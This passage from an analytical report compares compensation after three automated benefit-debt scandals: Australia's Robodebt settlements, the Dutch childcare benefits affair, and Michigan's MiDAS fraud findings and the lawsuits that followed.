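- distress and inconvenience resulting from financial loss, up to A$20,000
- personal injury, including a recognised psychiatric illness, up to A$50,000, with supporting medical evidence
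- aggravated damages, where the way the government pursued the debt made the harm significantly worse
- interest on these losses

The estate of someone who has died can claim too, and can recover funeral costs if the debt materially contributed to the death. The settlement also created a new category for people who had been close to someone who died in these circumstances and who developed a psychiatric illness after the death. Two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices addressed the court at the approval hearing.

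People get nothing if they received a letter about a mismatch but Centrelink then calculated their debt from their own payslips. Some objected that they had suffered the same anguish. Beach considered the exclusion fair because the government had never raised an unlawful debt against them, and Murphy had taken a similar view in 2021.

Letting claimants choose avoids forcing everybody through an assessment or giving badly harmed people a token sum, but it is expensive to run. If the administrator spends the full A$60 million, the cost will be about A$480 per registered claimant, nearly half of the smaller fixed payment. The government is paying this cost separately, so it does not reduce the compensation.

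### How many people registered

Only people who registered can receive money from the 2026 settlement. Services Australia sent the notices in November 2025, with a registration deadline of 6 March 2026, and the court later accepted late forms submitted by 15 May. According to the notice, group members who did nothing would be unable to claim but would still lose the right to sue. In 2021, by contrast, the government used its own records to sort people into categories, and the settlement covered eligible people whose current bank details the government held.

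Garbutt-Young reports that about 125,000 people registered, or 29 per cent of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. Beach gives a registration rate of 34.4 per cent, which implies a smaller eligible group. On either figure, around two-thirds or more will receive nothing, and some who registered may also be ineligible.

Beach would not draw strong conclusions from the registration rate. The case had been widely publicised, which should have encouraged people to register, but he acknowledged that many group members were likely to "struggle to deal with any kind of bureaucracy". One objector had made the same point about people who had not needed to register the first time. Requiring registration is a serious weakness in the design, since the original scheme had also penalised people for failing to answer an official letter. However, the court softened the rule by admitting late registrants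 and readmitting more than 500 people who had opted out.

The compensation fund also has to pay Omni Bridgeway, which financed the litigation. The company asked for A$71.25 million, or 15 per cent of the fund. Beach allowed A$35 million because he considered the larger sum out of proportion to the risk the company had taken. After that payment and some minor deductions, roughly A$440 million remains, an average of A$3,500 for each of the 125,000 people registered. If all 433,000 had registered, the average would have been about A$1,000.

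Few people are likely to receive exactly A$3,500, because most registrants have indicated that they will take a fixed payment. If 100,000 of them received A$1,750, the remaining 25,000 would share about A$265 million, or A$10,600 each. Low registration also helps to explain why the fixed payments are at the top of the ranges suggested in the notice. Paying A$1,750 to all 381,000 people from whom the government collected money would have cost A$667 million, far more than the fund holds. Any money left over goes back to the government.

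### Who paid, and what has changed

Australian taxpayers are paying for both settlements. The court ordered the Commonwealth (the federal government) to provide the money in 2026, without assigning the cost to a department's budget or requiring any official to contribute. Beach complained that ministers and their departments had been "insulated and detached" from the consequences of the risks they took. His complaint raises doubt about whether the cost will make another agency more careful.

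Garbutt-Young puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which matches the sum of the A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts and the two settlements of about A$660 million. Giving up the debts was not a cost in the same sense as the settlements, because the government had no right to them. The government also had to pay to run the scheme and identify everyone entitled to a refund.

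Individual officials may still face other consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was still investigating six people in 2025, according to the Mansfield Courier. Services Australia says the government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023, but the Courier quoted a complaint that it had yet to act on many of them.

The clearest legal change came in 2021, when Justice Murphy declared, with the government's consent, that the group members' debts were invalid where the government had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no other evidence of steady earnings. People the refund programme had missed could therefore enforce a legal right instead of relying on a minister's promise. But because the government settled the remaining claims, Australian courts have still not decided whether the Woolwich right covers welfare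 debts, or whether an agency owes a duty of care when it automates them.

The government also had to change the law so that it would not take back part of the compensation. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax, recovery arrangements and income testing* sets out the planned changes, under which the payments will not be taxed, treated as income or used to repay other government schemes. Recipients must still tell Centrelink if the money changes their savings or other assets, which can affect their benefits.

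Beach had estimated that all fixed payments would be made by February 2027, but Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, gives a window of October 2026 to March 2027. Payments for individual assessments should begin in mid-2028. Someone who became ill after receiving a false debt in 2016 and claims for that illness will have waited about 12 years for payment.

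## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax authority accused parents of childcare benefit fraud on thin evidence and demanded that they repay whole years of benefits. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Sandra Palmen, the junior finance minister in charge of the recovery operation, reports in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) that 69,577 parents had registered for compensation by the end of 2025 and that the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. The cabinet set aside €500 million in March 2020, but the operation is now expected to cost €11.3 billion by 2028.

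### The model, the rule and the officials

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of what working parents pay a nursery or childminder. The state pays it in advance and settles the amount after the year ends, so a parent can learn of a problem long after spending the money.

From 2013 the tax authority used a risk-classification model to choose which applications to check. The model learned from past cases, unlike Robodebt's averaging, and scored each application. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official who opened a high-scoring file had no information about the reasons for its score.

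The model therefore influenced who came under suspicion, but it did not calculate debts or stop payments. Many parents came under suspicion without it. A separate anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies, and the tax authority then stopped the benefits of an agency's clients as a group. It is unclear how many of the 43,753 recognised parents the model had selected.

The size of the debts resulted from how the tax authority interpreted the benefits legislation. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €10,000, and the parent must pay the other €2,000 herself, but she has proof of paying only €1,800. A proportional rule would cut her benefit by one-sixtieth, or about €167. The tax authority would instead have held that she had no right to any benefit for that year and demanded the full €10,000 back. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative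 court, accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

Officials added to the harm in ways that neither the model nor the rule required. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) lists the conduct that now counts as evidence of bias against a parent. It includes stopping the benefit without looking at the individual case, demanding far too many documents, failing to ask for a missing one, and refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity. Officials also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which disqualified them from a personal repayment plan. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has ruled on 31 individual complaints and, Palmen reports, found indirect racial discrimination in 27 of them and direct discrimination in one.

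The rule probably did the most damage to each family. If it had been proportional, a biased model would still have selected the wrong people for checks, but the parent in the example would have been billed €167.

### The €30,000 payment and the full assessment

The cabinet first planned to assess every family individually. When this proved slow, it promised in December 2020 to pay at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. Parents had until the end of 2023 to register. They didn't have to prove a loss, because officials at a new recovery agency quickly checked government records for signs that the tax authority had treated them wrongly.

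In the full assessment that came next, a caseworker goes through the records year by year, takes down the parent's account and explains what happened. If the agency intends to reject the claim for any year, an independent committee reviews the case first. The committee disagreed with the agency in only about 3 per cent of cases in 2025.

A recognised parent gets back the benefit wrongly withheld or reclaimed, plus 25 per cent of that amount for financial harm. For distress, the agency adds €500 for every half-year between the first bad news and its decision. Leaving aside interest and legal costs, a parent who lost €10,000 and waited ten years would be due €10,000 + €2,500 + €10,000, or €22,500. Because the minimum payment is €30,000, the parent receives that instead. Among parents who waited ten years, the minimum benefits anyone who lost less than €16,000. A parent who lost €40,000 over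 the same period receives €60,000.

The payment for distress grows by €1,000 for each year of delay, which in principle gives the agency a reason to hurry. But when a parent's calculated compensation is well below the minimum, another year's delay costs the state nothing under this formula. Of the 43,674 recognised parents whose assessment had ended by December 2025, 26,532 (61 per cent) had been awarded €30,000 or less, 11,704 between €30,000 and €60,000, and 1,864 more than €90,000. The average award was about €40,400. In answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, the ministry put total payments under these two schemes at just over €1.7 billion.

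The quick check missed about 14,740 parents, a third of all those recognised as victims. They succeeded only at the full assessment, where officials had more time and heard the parent's side, so the promise of fast money did little for them.

The €30,000 payment also saved less work than one might expect, because parents could take it and still ask for a full assessment, which could increase their compensation but not reduce it. Only 3,337 stopped after the first payment, so for almost everyone else the quick check was an extra stage. Robodebt's second settlement, by contrast, makes most claimants choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The Dutch agency finished the quick checks at the end of 2024 and nearly all the full assessments a year later, five years after the cabinet's promise.

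### Claims for further losses

For a parent who lost a house or a business, an extra 25 per cent may be far too little. Such parents can claim for further losses, and the state has changed the way they do so several times. These are the main routes:

| Route | What the parent must show | Who decides | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee for Actual Damage | That the benefit problems probably caused each loss, and how large it was | The committee advises and the recovery agency decides | The existing queue would have taken 10 to 20 more years |
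| SGH, an independent foundation | Their story, which a volunteer writes up; SGH then applies standard amounts | SGH calculates an offer, and the parent and the state sign a settlement | About three months to an offer, after any wait to start |
| MijnHerstel, the ministry's online service | Which standard losses they suffered, with documents and an explanation | The ministry makes an offer and both sides sign a settlement | An offer is possible after about a month |
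| Individual calculation, opened in summer 2026 | Cause and amount, on the committee's stricter terms | The recovery agency, with independent advice on disputed points | Too new to judge |

The committee's method is the most exact, but it was too slow for the number of cases. The committee gave about 550 opinions in 2025. That year, some 8,900 parents who had applied before the new routes opened had not yet switched to one of them. At that rate, working through their cases would have taken about 16 years, which matches the ministry's estimate. Since September 2026, the ministry has moved parents who don't choose a route to MijnHerstel, though they can still switch to SGH.

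Princess Laurentien of the Netherlands founded Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH) to let parents tell their story instead of filling in forms. Of the 1,411 settlements it had concluded after its pilot phase, 926 were worth more than €60,000, on top of the earlier compensation. The government had budgeted for 14,000 settlements in 2025, but SGH completed about 1,300. In July 2026, 2,016 parents were at the stage of having their account written, the largest group at any step (SGH, 2026). Listening carefully takes time, and it seems impossible to automate without losing what parents value in it.

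The standard-amount routes were supposed to solve this problem. By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had applied for further damages, and the ministry expected the total to reach 26,000. MijnHerstel had about 2,300 applicants and had dealt with just over 500, of whom around 75 had signed a settlement. SGH was handling about 7,250 claims.

Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five parents choose SGH over MijnHerstel, even though both routes use the same principles and MijnHerstel is faster. SGH was closing about 300 cases a month in September and needed to close at least 675 to meet the cabinet's target of making everyone an offer by the end of 2027. Over the 15 months from October 2026, SGH would close 4,500 cases at the September rate and about 10,100 at the required rate. In *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie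 toeslagen* (2026), a set of parliamentary questions to the ministry, the member of parliament Moinat cites a newspaper report that parents wait 180 days before SGH takes up their claim.

Palmen has appointed a task force and warned that speeding up the process may demand more of parents and their lawyers. About 1,000 people had registered with SGH but taken no further steps. Some may have given up, and others may find it hard to relive the events.

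### Debts, children and former partners

To keep creditors from taking the €30,000, the state cancels the debts that recognised parents and their partners owed to public bodies before 2021, except for criminal penalties and debts arising from abuse or fraud. Parents don't have to apply, and public bodies usually tell them within three months which debts they have cancelled. By the end of 2025 this had removed €1.06 billion of debt, an average of about €24,000 per recognised parent. Nearly half of it was student debt.

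Private debts require more effort from parents, who must submit them to an organisation of municipal credit banks within six months of recognition and get a decision in about eight and a half weeks. The state pays only arrears that fell due between 2006 and mid-2021, not the whole loan. By the end of 2025, it had paid €215.8 million for 15,502 parents. A loan from a relative counts only if there is a court judgment or a notarised document, which few families would think to arrange. Parents who had struggled to pay off their arrears before the compensation arrived generally can't get that money back under the debt scheme, even though those who had waited could have the same arrears paid for them.

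Children receive up to €10,000, depending on their age in July 2023, and don't have to prove that the affair harmed them. By the end of 2025, the agency had made decisions for 99 per cent of the 122,715 children it knew of and had paid 115,368. Former partners who meet the legal definition get a flat €10,000 but have to apply. The agency had received 8,434 applications and paid 5,261 people.

These payments are quick because they do not depend on what happened to the individual. The government says that a parent's claim for further damages covers the whole family's losses, such as a student loan that a child took out because the household had lost income. The child therefore depends on how the parent spends the money.

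A court has now challenged this arrangement. In November 2026, the District Court of The Hague held that the state had acted unlawfully towards one affected mother's children, because it could have foreseen that years of debt collection would harm them (van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*). The judgment is interim and concerns only that family. The following week, three members of parliament put questions to the ministry about it (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). If other courts agree, more than 100,000 children could have an argument for individual damages, and the agency would face the same problem of proof again.

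A smaller scheme covers people whom officials treated unfairly over rent, healthcare and child benefits. The agency identifies them from its own files and pays them without an application, which works only if the files are complete and the agency reads them correctly. By the end of 2025, it had paid about 4,800 people whom officials had wrongly accused of intent or gross negligence. Some parents who were refused a payment suspect that officials had labelled them this way too. The Council of State ruled that the agency must disclose more information in such cases (Raad van State, *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie*, 2026).

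### Did the state pay the wrong people?

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) attributes the figure to seven people closely involved in the assessments. NRC had also seen internal emails and memos in which staff warned of the problem, and reported that senior officials and politicians ignored the warnings. The extra cases allegedly delayed help for the real victims.

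Much of the argument concerns missing letters. The recovery agency could treat a decision to stop a benefit as biased if the tax authority had made it because a parent hadn't replied, and could not show that it had written to them. The agency did not use an existing database of outgoing letters for these assessments. Government auditors have since found the database reliable, and Palmen accepts that not using it may affect whether the payments were lawful.

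The ministry called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. It says the database records only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent answered, and that parents often qualify for several reasons at once. To find out who had qualified only because of a missing letter, it would have to repeat the full assessments, which it refuses to do. Nobody will have to repay. The ministry's first point is fair, since sending a letter doesn't prove that the authority handled the case properly. But without new assessments, nobody can verify or disprove the figure of 20,000.

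Even if NRC is right, the direct cost of the error would be at least €600 million, about 5 per cent of the total budget. The knock-on costs could be larger, because recognition also brings debt cancellation, payments to the children and a right to claim further damages. A generous threshold costs far more when every other scheme relies on the same yes-or-no decision than when it leads to a single payment. The ministry is now considering whether the letter database could help to prevent costs from accumulating in this way in later schemes.

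The case for the lump sum is still strong. The victims had already spent years failing to satisfy officials who demanded proof, and the authority's files were often poor. A strict test would have repeated that experience and rejected some people who deserved the money. The objection is that the state set the amount, €30,000, so high that it attracted weak claims, and then used the same staff to examine every claim. Registrations rose from 31,325 in April 2021 to about 69,600, though publicity and trust in the scheme would explain part of that increase.

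For badly harmed families, however, €30,000 was too little from the start, and these families also waited longest. The last settlements negotiated through the ministry's earlier route for complex cases had a median of €74,480 after deducting the first compensation, and an average of about €100,000. Paying everyone less and moving staff to the serious cases sooner might have treated these families better, though it would have been politically difficult in early 2021.

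### What caused the delays

The first delay came before the recovery operation began. In 2017 the National Ombudsman examined the cases of 232 families whose benefit the tax authority had stopped because they used the same childminding agency, and recommended compensation. Palmen, then a legal adviser at the tax authority, gave similar advice in an internal memo that year. The families received nothing until the end of 2019. Paying them promptly would have forced the authority to look for similar cases while the records were fresher, though it would not have helped all the other affected families.

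Parliamentary inquiries that reported in 2020 and 2024 dealt mainly with how the injustice had come about, and they blamed parliament and the courts as well as officials. Chris van Dam, who chaired the first inquiry, later led a committee on the recovery. In January 2025 the committee recommended replacing the many routes for claiming damages with two that shared a single set of standard amounts. The government told the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house, that it had welcomed this advice and carried it out.

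The committee also identified work that slowed everyone down. The ministry reviewed every damage calculation that SGH produced until August 2025. The agency had promised parents a personal file containing nearly every document about all their benefits. Staff could finish very few of these files, and when the agency phoned parents who were still waiting, most said they needed no further information.

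In its audit of 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) similarly judged that the recovery was progressing steadily but that the handling of further damages was worrying. A year later, its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026) pointed out that correcting past errors takes a great deal of staff time while the ministry must also collect taxes and pay benefits every day.

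Disputes also take up staff time. Parents had lodged 19,903 objections by the end of 2025, and 8,703 were still open. The agency agreed at least partly with the parent in 37 per cent of the objections it decided. That rate is high for an organisation set up to be generous, though it excludes the many objections that were settled or withdrawn.

Dutch law also lets people demand a penalty payment when a public body misses a deadline. By the end of 2025, the agency had paid parents €59 million in these penalties, after more than 50,000 notices. Courts had upheld 18,742 appeals about late decisions. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. The ministry called this worrying and accepted that its system could not handle the numbers. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026) reports that two district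 courts continued to impose penalties anyway.

Financial penalties may help when an agency is neglecting its work, but not when it can't recruit enough experienced lawyers. They may also change the order in which people get help, since those who complain receive attention first. On 2 December 2026, the Council of State (Raad van State) said it could not set a realistic deadline for decisions on actual damage and would keep giving the agency the standard two weeks (*Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen*, 2026).

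The government is also trying to end some of the work. A bill sent to parliament in October would set out the steps and time limits for the practical help that municipalities give to families (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). The cabinet had earlier announced September 2027 as the final registration date for that help.

### What the operation costs

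The €11.3 billion estimate is about 23 times the first budget. More parents came forward than the cabinet had expected, and parliament and the government kept adding people and types of loss to the operation. The estimate was recently €11.6 billion and fell only because the agency failed to spend some of its 2025 budget on time. Palmen expects to need most of that money later.

About €7 billion of the total belongs to the years 2020 to 2025. How much of this reached families is harder to establish, but the published figures allow a rough calculation:

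| Payment or benefit to families, to the end of 2025 | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation from the quick check and full assessment | €1.8 billion |
| Public debts cancelled | €1.1 billion |
| Private debts paid or refunded, including formal debt arrangements | €0.3 billion |
| Children, if all had received the €10,000 maximum | €1.2 billion |
| Further damages for 3,348 parents, assuming €100,000 each | €0.3 billion |
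| Former partners and penalties for lateness | €0.1 billion |

These total about €4.7 billion, even with a figure for the children that is certainly too high. At least €2 billion therefore went on everything else, which is more than the state paid parents in basic compensation. Not all of that was overhead, since it includes municipal support, legal aid and smaller schemes.

At the end of 2025, when nearly all the assessments were over, the recovery agency alone had the equivalent of 1,889 full-time staff, or one for every 23 recognised parents. At an assumed €100,000 each, they would cost €189 million a year. Robodebt's refunds, which required no assessment of individual harm, were much simpler to administer.

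### The data protection fines

The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, including in the risk model. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over a blacklist of people suspected of fraud, which extended well beyond childcare benefit. Together, the fines equal less than 0.1 per cent of the cost of the recovery.

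None of the money from the fines went to the parents, because it only moved between public accounts. The fines established publicly that the authority had broken the law, which may have helped people argue their cases. Victims of a data protection breach have to bring a separate claim for compensation. The €59 million in penalties for late decisions, by contrast, went directly to the parents who had been kept waiting.

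## Michigan's automated fraud findings against unemployed workers

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS make fraud findings without staff involvement. MiDAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. The agency later reversed about 44,000 findings from this period, including some that staff had helped to make. Some of the accused sued the state for damages, and others sued the officials and software companies behind the system.

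### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

A case usually began when a former employer objected to a claim or MiDAS found that someone's benefits overlapped with their wages. Like Robodebt, MiDAS relied on averaged income. It also searched back six years, so many of the people it selected had stopped claiming benefits long before.

MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, which a dissenting judge describes in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 federal appeal decision available on FindLaw. The form did not use the word "fraud". The agency asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, but the software ignored the answer "no". It then asked why they believed they were entitled to benefits and offered eight answers. MiDAS found fraud if the person chose "I needed the money", if they said that someone else had filed or reported for them, or if no reply arrived within ten days. Four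 other answers led to a demand for repayment without a fraud finding, and only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process.

Most of the automatic fraud findings were made because people had not replied to the agency, according to a US Department of Labor investigation. Many never knew they had been contacted, because MiDAS sent messages to online accounts they no longer used and addresses where they no longer lived. Thousands of letters came back as undeliverable, and the agency did not follow them up.

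When the alleged fraud involved $500 or more, the state charged a 400 per cent penalty on top of repayment, so someone accused of fraudulently collecting $1,000 would owe $5,000. With interest compounded daily, the bill would reach about $8,080 after four years. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could seize tax refunds and garnish wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo checked her credit report before filing for bankruptcy and discovered that she supposedly owed $34,475. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for some of the accused, told Michigan Public that some had pleaded guilty to crimes they had not committed.

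### How many findings were wrong

Reports of the scandal often put the system's error rate at 93 per cent. That figure comes from a 2016 review in which the agency, working with the Department of Labor, found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017). The agency carried out the review, though some court documents credit it to the state's Auditor General. The review covered only cases the computer had decided alone, so the percentage doesn't apply to all 53,633 fraud cases the state had counted by then.

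The agency went on to review every fraud penalty from the period that nobody had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results:

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
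| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The 40,195 cases probably include the 22,427 from the first review. If they do, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the rest. The best overall estimate of the reversal rate for fully automated findings is therefore 85 per cent.

A reversed fraud finding did not always mean the person had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most reversals, people had received benefits they were not due but had not intended to commit fraud. It had an obvious interest in describing its mistakes this way, and some of its evidence was poor. Partway through the review, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72 per cent of the reversals in partly automated cases to the use of averaged wages.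 The Department of Labor had forbidden that method, so the agency dropped those cases unless an employer supplied weekly figures. Some of these people may well have been working while they claimed benefits, but the agency could not show it without those figures.

The 44 per cent rate also suggests that adding an investigator is a limited safeguard, because an investigator who relies on averaged wages will make the same mistake as the software.

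Appeals had settled only 4,955 cases, about 7 per cent of the total. Without a general review, nearly all the wrong findings would have stood.

### What the state refunded

After the first review, the agency began refunding $5.4 million to 2,571 people, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). That is an average of $2,100 each. By August 2017 the total had reached $20.8 million. Most people whose fraud findings the agency reversed were owed no refund, often because it had not yet collected anything from them. Unlike the defendants in Nelson v. Colorado, those who were owed money did not have to bring a separate case to prove their innocence.

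The Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency (2017) noted that repayments came from the state's Penalties and Interest Contingency Fund. The unemployment agency had been depositing the penalties it collected in the same fund, so it was partly returning claimants' own money. The dissenting judge in Cahoo observed that the agency's operating fund grew by $152 million while it used MiDAS. It is unclear how much of that growth came from false findings, but refunds alone would have given the agency little reason to avoid such findings.

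### The deadline in Bauserman

Grant Bauserman claimed benefits between September 2013 and March 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested through its website before the deadline, but the agency seized his tax refund in June 2015. He began a class action on 9 September. Three weeks later the agency declared its finding "null and void", and it later returned everything it had taken.

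Bauserman sued in the Court of Claims, which hears cases against the state. People suing there had six months to file a claim or give notice of one, and the agency argued that he was too late. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*, the Michigan Court of Appeals considered whether the six months began with the notice of the fraud finding or with the seizure of the money. He had sued nine months after the notice but less than three months after the seizure.

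The Court of Appeals counted the six-month filing deadline from the notice and ruled against him in 2017. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2019, holding that the harm he complained of happened when the state took his property. Teddy Broe, who had missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he no longer used, could also continue his claim. A third claimant, Karl Williams, could not, because he had filed more than six months after the state took his property.

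This deadline later determined who could share in the settlement. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023), the class was limited to people with automated fraud findings whose money the agency first collected on or after 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman sued. It therefore excluded people who had been without their money for longer.

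### Can people claim damages from the state?

Sovereign immunity generally prevents people from suing a state for damages without its consent. One justification is that elected legislators, not judges, should decide how to spend public money. In 1987, Michigan's Supreme Court held that immunity did not block claims that the state had violated its own constitution, but the justices did not agree on when such claims could lead to damages.

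The Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people can claim damages for constitutional violations. Justice Cavanagh, writing for the majority, reasoned that a right without a remedy is not really a right. Under the ruling, damages are unavailable if the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right, or if another branch has already provided a remedy that protects the right at least as well as a lawsuit would.

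The agency said the appeals available under unemployment law were enough. Cavanagh disagreed because Bauserman and Broe were complaining that the state had taken their property without proper warning or a chance to respond, not disputing a benefits decision. The majority also held that the state can be liable for what its employees do even when they are not following an official policy.

Justice Welch joined the majority but would have limited damages to violations of the constitution's Declaration of Rights. She added that an adequate remedy need not cover every loss, and that a refund or a better procedure might sometimes be enough.

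Justice Viviano, joined by Justice Zahra, dissented. He accepted that courts can order the government to stop an unconstitutional practice, but thought only the legislature could create a right to damages. He also objected that the majority's test gave legislators no guidance, since a remedy would count as adequate only if the judges would have chosen it themselves. Justice Clement dissented separately. She would have kept the existing test, which nobody had asked the court to replace, and refused damages under it.

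Viviano's criticism of the test seems fair, because legislators can't easily know in advance what will satisfy it. But without damages, Bauserman would have had no claim for anything beyond his refund, however much harm the seizure caused. He would have been in much the same position under English law. US federal law is also restrictive. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) points out that the US Supreme Court had just "all but eliminated" damages claims based directly on the federal constitution.

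The Michigan court assumed for the purposes of its ruling that the claimants' allegations were true. It did not find the agency liable, and the parties settled before trial.

### What the $20 million bought

The legislature set aside $20 million in taxpayer money for the settlement in September 2022. The parties announced the deal in October, and the Court of Claims gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

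The lawyers and the agency drew up a list of class members and their financial losses. People on the list had to return a registration form and a claim form by April 2023, but they did not have to prove their losses if they agreed with the listed figure. They could apply separately to a hardship fund. As with Robodebt's second settlement, those who did nothing could lose both the payment and their right to sue.

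Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that about 3,200 people joined, slightly more than in Carr's account. That makes the average about $6,250 each before legal fees, or about $4,170 if fees took a third.

There is no published average for the penalties, but the four remaining claimants in the Cahoo case give some idea of their size. The agency demanded an average of $24,700 from them before interest, and four-fifths of that, about $19,700, was penalty. The average settlement share was roughly a third of that penalty. However, people who sue probably have larger bills than most, and few people ever paid the full amount demanded.

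It is fairer to compare the settlement with the money the agency took. The settlement came on top of refunds, and its average share was about three times the $2,100 average in the first round of refunds. Michael Pitt, one of the claimants' lawyers, said that everyone would receive more than 100 per cent of their losses, with substantial extra for those who had suffered a traumatic event. That may be true of the losses on the list, but it is hard to believe that it covers every bankruptcy and lost home. The settlement also did not help people who had lost a job because of a fraud finding if the agency had collected no money from them.

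### Suing the officials and the software companies

In March 2017 a separate group sued three contractors and 19 agency employees in federal court. The contractors were FAST Enterprises, which configured the software; CSG Government Solutions, which managed the project; and SAS, a data analytics company. The claimants relied mainly on section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue those who use state power to violate their constitutional rights. It does not allow damages claims against the state itself.

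The plaintiffs argued that the defendants had denied them due process and equal protection and had seized their property unreasonably. They also brought claims under Michigan law and under the federal statute on seizing tax refunds to collect benefit debts.

The officials' main defence was qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages for violating someone's constitutional rights unless earlier cases had clearly established that such conduct was unlawful. The rule is meant to let officials make difficult decisions without fearing lawsuits over points no court has settled. It also makes damages hard to get when officials use a new method, because there may be no similar earlier case.

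At first this defence failed against the most important claim, that the state had violated due process. According to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the federal appeals court allowed that claim to proceed because the right to a hearing before losing benefits was already well established. The court rejected the equal protection claim because nobody had alleged that the officials intentionally singled out the workers, and it held that the law on unreasonable seizure was not clear enough in this setting.

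In December 2020 the trial judge, David Lawson, refused to let the case proceed as a class action because the court would have to examine what each person had received to decide whether they had been given proper notice. The defendants now faced a handful of claims instead of tens of thousands, which removed much of the pressure on them. Suzette Heathcote then tried to join the case and revive the class action, but the courts held that she had waited too long.

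Lawson's 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, dismissed the claims against three officials who had not shaped the policies or forms. Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's former director, and Stephen Geskey, who had led its policy group, remained defendants. Lawson also held that a jury could find FAST and CSG liable. Both companies had argued that the agency made the decisions, but he thought they could still be responsible if the harm was a foreseeable result of their work.

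The evidence against CSG was stronger. The company had helped write the specification for a system that could decide cases "without staff intervention" and had recommended averaging earnings when better information was missing. In its favour, CSG had advised the agency to tell people plainly that the questionnaire concerned fraud, but the agency ignored the advice. FAST had less influence over policy, but it built the system and the templates for its letters.

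FAST argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Private companies do not get qualified immunity, but they can sometimes defend themselves by showing they relied on the law at the time. Lawson rejected FAST's defense because Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims, and software is not a representative.

The two officials appealed and won in 2023. By then it was clear that none of the four remaining claimants had had current benefits cut off. The agency had accused them of fraud over past payments, sent notices, and taken money months or years later. The majority thought MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy", but said the officials could not have known from earlier cases that these forms and appeal rights were inadequate. The dissenting judge replied that the harm occurred when MiDAS issued the fraud finding, so a later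 chance to appeal could not remedy it. She wanted a jury to hear the case.

The Michigan Supreme Court had ruled that the harm occurred when property was seized, so Bauserman's claim met the filing deadline. In Cahoo, the same timing helped the officials, because by then the agency had sent notices and offered an appeal. The majority follows the precedents closely but gives too little weight to how unlikely people were to see those notices.

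The claims against the contractors survived that appeal. *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reports that the claimants dropped the suit in January 2024 as the companies settled. As a result, no court decided whether FAST or CSG was liable.

### How a contract can divide the bill

A public body can use its contract to make a vendor share the cost of errors. In a warranty, the vendor promises that the system will work in a certain way, and the public body can claim against the vendor if it doesn't. In an indemnity, the vendor promises to cover the public body's costs when other people sue. Vendors usually try to limit both with a liability cap, often tied to the contract price, and may refuse to cover indirect losses.

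If a vendor's indemnity is capped at $5 million and the state pays victims $20 million, the state can recover $5 million and taxpayers pay the other $15 million. If the state instead indemnifies the vendor, taxpayers may pay even for the vendor's own mistakes. These terms bind only the state and the vendor, so a cap would not normally limit what victims could claim from the vendor directly.

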